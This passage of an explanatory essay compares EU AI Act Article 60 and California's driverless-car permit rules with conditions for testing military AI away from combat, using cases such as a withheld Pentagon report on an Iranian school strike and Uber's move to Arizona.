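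The full investigation might settle some of this. Investigators reportedly submitted it in April, and Democratic senators called for its release on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). Without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the remedy is better data, more time for human reviewers, or changes to the software. A person who approves a target using the same outdated record will repeat its mistake, and witnesses told Congress in September that requiring a person to approve each target may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

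### How civilian law permits trials on the public

Civilian law in Europe and California allows developers to try unfinished AI outside the laboratory, under conditions.

Article 60 of the European Union's AI Act covers real-world tests of certain high-risk systems before they go on sale, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The developer must submit a testing plan to a national authority for approval. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. A test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by another six months after explaining why to the authority.

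Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without penalty. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would make the test impossible, but the test must not then harm the people involved. Qualified staff must oversee the system and be able to reverse or disregard its predictions, recommendations and decisions. After a serious incident, the developer must fix the problem at once, or else suspend or end the test.

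These rules suit software that gives advice. An employer can reconsider a job applicant whom a model wrongly rejected during a trial, but nobody can reverse a collision. The Act also limits test subjects to people who participate, so a passer-by has no right to be asked. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending Article 60 to AI in products such as medical devices, with a separate route for products such as vehicles and aircraft. Both limits would matter more if the article covered physical products, because their failures can injure people who never consented to a test.

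The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company testing the vehicle-recognition module for an army therefore does not need an Article 60 plan, even if it flies the drone near a town. The exclusion would not cover a version of the module adapted for civilian use.

Tests of driverless cars in California expose everyone on the road, and almost nobody can consent. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles gives permission in stages, with separate permits for testing with a trained safety driver, testing without a driver, and general deployment. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies testing the cars must have $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee and report collisions to the state within ten days. Before testing without a driver, they must also notify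 local authorities and explain to the police and fire services how to deal with the cars.

The public can comment on permits but cannot block them. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at all hours, despite objections from city officials. Driverless cars had gotten in the way of the city's fire crews. Less than two months later, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, and the state suspended the company's driverless permits. The system therefore met van de Poel's condition about stopping an experiment better than his condition about influence over it.

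A state's permit rules also apply only within that state. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a $150 testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which required no such permit for tests with a safety driver. One of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg there fifteen months later. A permit requirement might not have prevented her death, since California also allowed tests with safety drivers, and the driver's inattention was a main cause. But the move shows how easily a developer can avoid a local rule, and armies can likewise move trials to a more permissive country.

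### Conditions for military trials away from combat

Most of these civilian conditions could apply to a naval craft in a harbour or a drone over farmland, where no enemy is present and postponing a test by days would not lead to deaths.

| Civilian condition | Use in a military trial away from combat |
|---|---|
| Approved plan (EU) | Workable if the approver is outside the programme and can examine secret details in confidence |
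| Time limit (EU) | Workable, with a new decision before any extension |
| Notice to local authorities (California) | Workable if the notice gives the time and area but not the purpose |
| Trained operators and staged permits (California) | Workable, with a minimum crew and a new permit before the crew is reduced |
| Collision reports within ten days (California) | Workable, with technical details left out of the public version |
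| Insurance (California) | Workable, or the government can promise to compensate victims itself |
| Informed consent (EU) | Workable for crews and test staff who are free to refuse, but not for everyone nearby |
| Reversible effects (EU) | Workable in shadow mode, but not for a moving boat or an armed drone |

Testers may be able to warn people about a live test without revealing what they are testing. Armed forces already publish warnings that tell sailors and pilots to avoid an area during firing practice, without saying which weapon they are testing. A similar notice could tell rowers in a harbour which stretch of water to avoid.

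Tests of physical systems can't rely on undoing mistakes, so they have to protect outsiders by keeping them at a distance. If a drone boat travels at 15 metres per second and an operator needs four seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the boat covers 60 metres before it begins to slow down. If it then needs another 40 metres to stop, the team has to keep outsiders more than 100 metres away, and further if the link to the boat might fail. A reviewer can check this distance without seeing secret software, and can require the team to measure it again after each update that affects the controls.

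Choosing who approves the trials is harder. A navy that reviews its own harbour trials has the same reasons for optimism as any other buyer, while a civilian harbour authority may know nothing about autonomous boats. Military engineers outside the programme could certify the stopping distance, and the harbour authority could decide whether that much water can be kept clear. Either should be able to refuse, and the test crew should need both to approve again before it reduces its own numbers or switches off a safeguard on the day.
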